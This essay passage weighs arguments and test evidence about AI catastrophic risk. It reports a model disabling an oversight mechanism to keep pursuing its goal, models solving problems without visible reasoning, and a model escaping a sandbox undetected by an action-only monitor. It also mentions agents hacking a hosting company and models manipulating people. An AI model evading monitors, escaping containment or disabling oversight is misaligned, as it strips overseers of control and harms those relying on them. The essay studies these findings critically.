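Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution. Nobody watching natural selection could have predicted that it would produce a creature that loves ice cream, and they think it is just as hard to predict what an AI will want once it has more power. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection could only alter the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing of what a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts all of the network's internal settings directly, which they think is more like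 how a child learns. If everyone around a child thinks lending money at interest is immoral, the child will very probably grow up to think so too.

This is a claim about how two processes work, so Meera can assess it without asking who is making it. It weakens the comparison with evolution, and she should probably become less sure that training will go wrong. But people also abandon the morality they grew up with, sometimes when they become powerful enough to ignore it, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear a change of that kind. A reader of the essay pointed out that the motives needn't be alien, because a single human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too.

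The essay also disputes the idea that engineers will have only one try. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, engineers can learn from their mistakes only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and after that their methods have to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a wide range between helpless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, is in between, since nobody could easily switch it off but it can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through this range, which would give developers time to notice and fix problems, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

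Meera already had to judge how much time there will be. Barnett and colleagues are probably right that developers will get many tries if capabilities grow steadily. But developers will get fewer if AI greatly speeds up AI research, and they can only fix the problems they notice.

A broader complaint in the essay is that the book has almost no experimental evidence for its central claim. Another reader objected that some dangerous behaviour shouldn't be expected until systems are very capable, so its absence today proves little. The same reader added that a logical argument can be good without an experiment. That is true, but a valid argument can't make its conclusion more certain than its premises, and Meera's premises are about machines. If her theory predicts nothing about existing machines, she has only her judgement to rely on, which the debunking argument calls into question.

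Barnett and colleagues therefore strengthen the claim about independent support more than any of the critics who compare AI-risk belief with religion. But a reader they convinced would give up the belief because its arguments had failed, and wouldn't need a theory of its origin. The claim they argue against, that disaster is nearly certain, is also much stronger than AI-risk belief.

They have an interest of their own, because they founded an AI company. Their essay begins, "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." That interest has no bearing on how much information a genome holds, but it is a reason for caution about their judgement that there will be time to put things right, just as Meera's habits are a reason for caution about her judgement.

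### Hanna, who read the test results

Hanna had heard the theoretical arguments and thought them idle. She became worried when she read what happened in tests of current models.

Joe Benton worked on safety at Anthropic. His *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) mentions hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models manipulating people on the internet. But he also thinks that AI agents cleverer than any living person may exist within a couple of years, and that belief depends on the same kind of judgement that Meera makes.

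Two findings from late 2026 illustrate the evidence available to Hanna. In December, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers often have one AI system watch another by reading its actions, the reasoning it writes down, or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The earlier models that AISI tested had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. The testers also told models to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program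 can reach. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

The other finding is more reassuring. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted the claim as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The researchers had seen only Anthropic's internal version of that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed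 nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared far more private data, also found the catastrophic risk from the company's July models low, but added that those models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold.

These results are evidence about machines, so the claim that Hanna has no independent support is false. If the December report increases her worry and METR's reviews ease it, the epistemic premise is also false in her case.

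METR's reviews are also slight evidence against the epistemic premise as it applies to the reviewers. If people who study dangerous AI for a living expected the end out of habit, they might well have concluded that it was near. METR's reviewers instead found that the risk was low. A critic can answer that prophets often say "not yet", but the reviewers attributed the low risk to models' limited capabilities, and other people can measure whether those limits still hold.

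But the results directly support a narrower claim than AI-risk belief. The sandbox figure shows what one model could do when testers told it to escape. METR's reasoning implies that the risk will grow with capabilities unless something else improves. Hanna still has to judge whether safeguards will keep up before she can conclude that there is a substantial chance of catastrophe. She is less exposed to the debunking argument than Meera because she relies less on judgement and can correct that judgement each time someone tests a new model.

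### Reading danger into the results

A critic can reply that Hanna sees danger in the results because she inherited the habit of looking for it. The sandbox test leaves some room for this. The 45% rate of undetected escapes excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped undetected in about 16%. The testers used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. A person's expectations may therefore affect whether they remember the 45% or the refusals.

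The best support for this reply comes from AISI's own researchers. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. People were enchanted when a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and saw from the tapes that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. The earlier researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and hadn't ruled out the dull explanation that the apes signed more or less at random until somebody fed or tickled them.

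Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the research on scheming. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a goal and told it that nothing else mattered. The model then learned that its developers wanted something different, and sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism to keep pursuing its original goal. The researchers called this scheming, but the model may simply have been following its instructions. Summerfield and colleagues want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

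Summerfield and colleagues' comparison with ape-language research shows that researchers can read too much into what they see, but it doesn't show that religion is the reason. The ape researchers were fond of their animals, hoped to become famous and expected the apes to converse, but they weren't expecting the end of the world. Some results also leave more room for interpretation than others. Deciding whether a model meant to deceive somebody is much like deciding what the chimpanzee Washoe meant by "water bird". Counting how often a program gets out of a sandbox without setting off an alarm requires less interpretation, but it measures only an ability. Summerfield and colleagues distinguish ability from propensity, which is what a model tends to do without being asked.

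To test the critic's reply, worried and unworried researchers could record their predictions before testers try the sandbox on a new model. Each researcher would estimate the probability that the model escapes undetected in more than half its attempts, and write down how much each possible result would change their mind about catastrophe. If the worried group kept predicting worse results than the testers found, the critic would have good evidence that something other than the facts was shaping that group's expectations.

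AISI has run a partial version of this test. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes AISI's May 2026 report, which drew on 25 expert interviews and set out how people might lose the ability to oversee AI. In December, Taylor and colleagues found that some of the properties they tracked had weakened faster than they had expected. AISI both made the forecast and checked it, so this is a weaker test than one with rival forecasters and an independent referee. Still, habitual pessimists would more often have overestimated the weakening than underestimated it.

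Another test is to have outsiders read the evidence. Researchers could give fraud investigators transcripts of a model's behaviour, mixed with transcripts from control runs in which the model had no reason to deceive anyone, without telling them what the experiment was about. If the investigators and the safety researchers saw deceit in the same transcripts, an inherited habit would be a poor explanation of the researchers' reading. If only the safety researchers saw deceit, the critic's reply would look much stronger.

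METR, which might seem a natural choice of outsider, says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, in a statement quoted by Gyges (2026) in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* It also shares a research centre with some of them, and Benton was about to move there from Anthropic. Gyges fears that these ties would make METR too lenient with Anthropic, whereas critics of AI-risk belief suspect the opposite fault. Air-accident investigators would have less reason to be biased in either direction.

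The same form of argument can also apply to people who confidently dismiss the risk. Kahane points out that both sides of a dispute may have beliefs open to debunking explanations. If someone believes AI is safe only because they grew up assuming that every scare is a false alarm, would have believed it whatever the tests showed, and has no other support for it, then their confidence is unjustified too.
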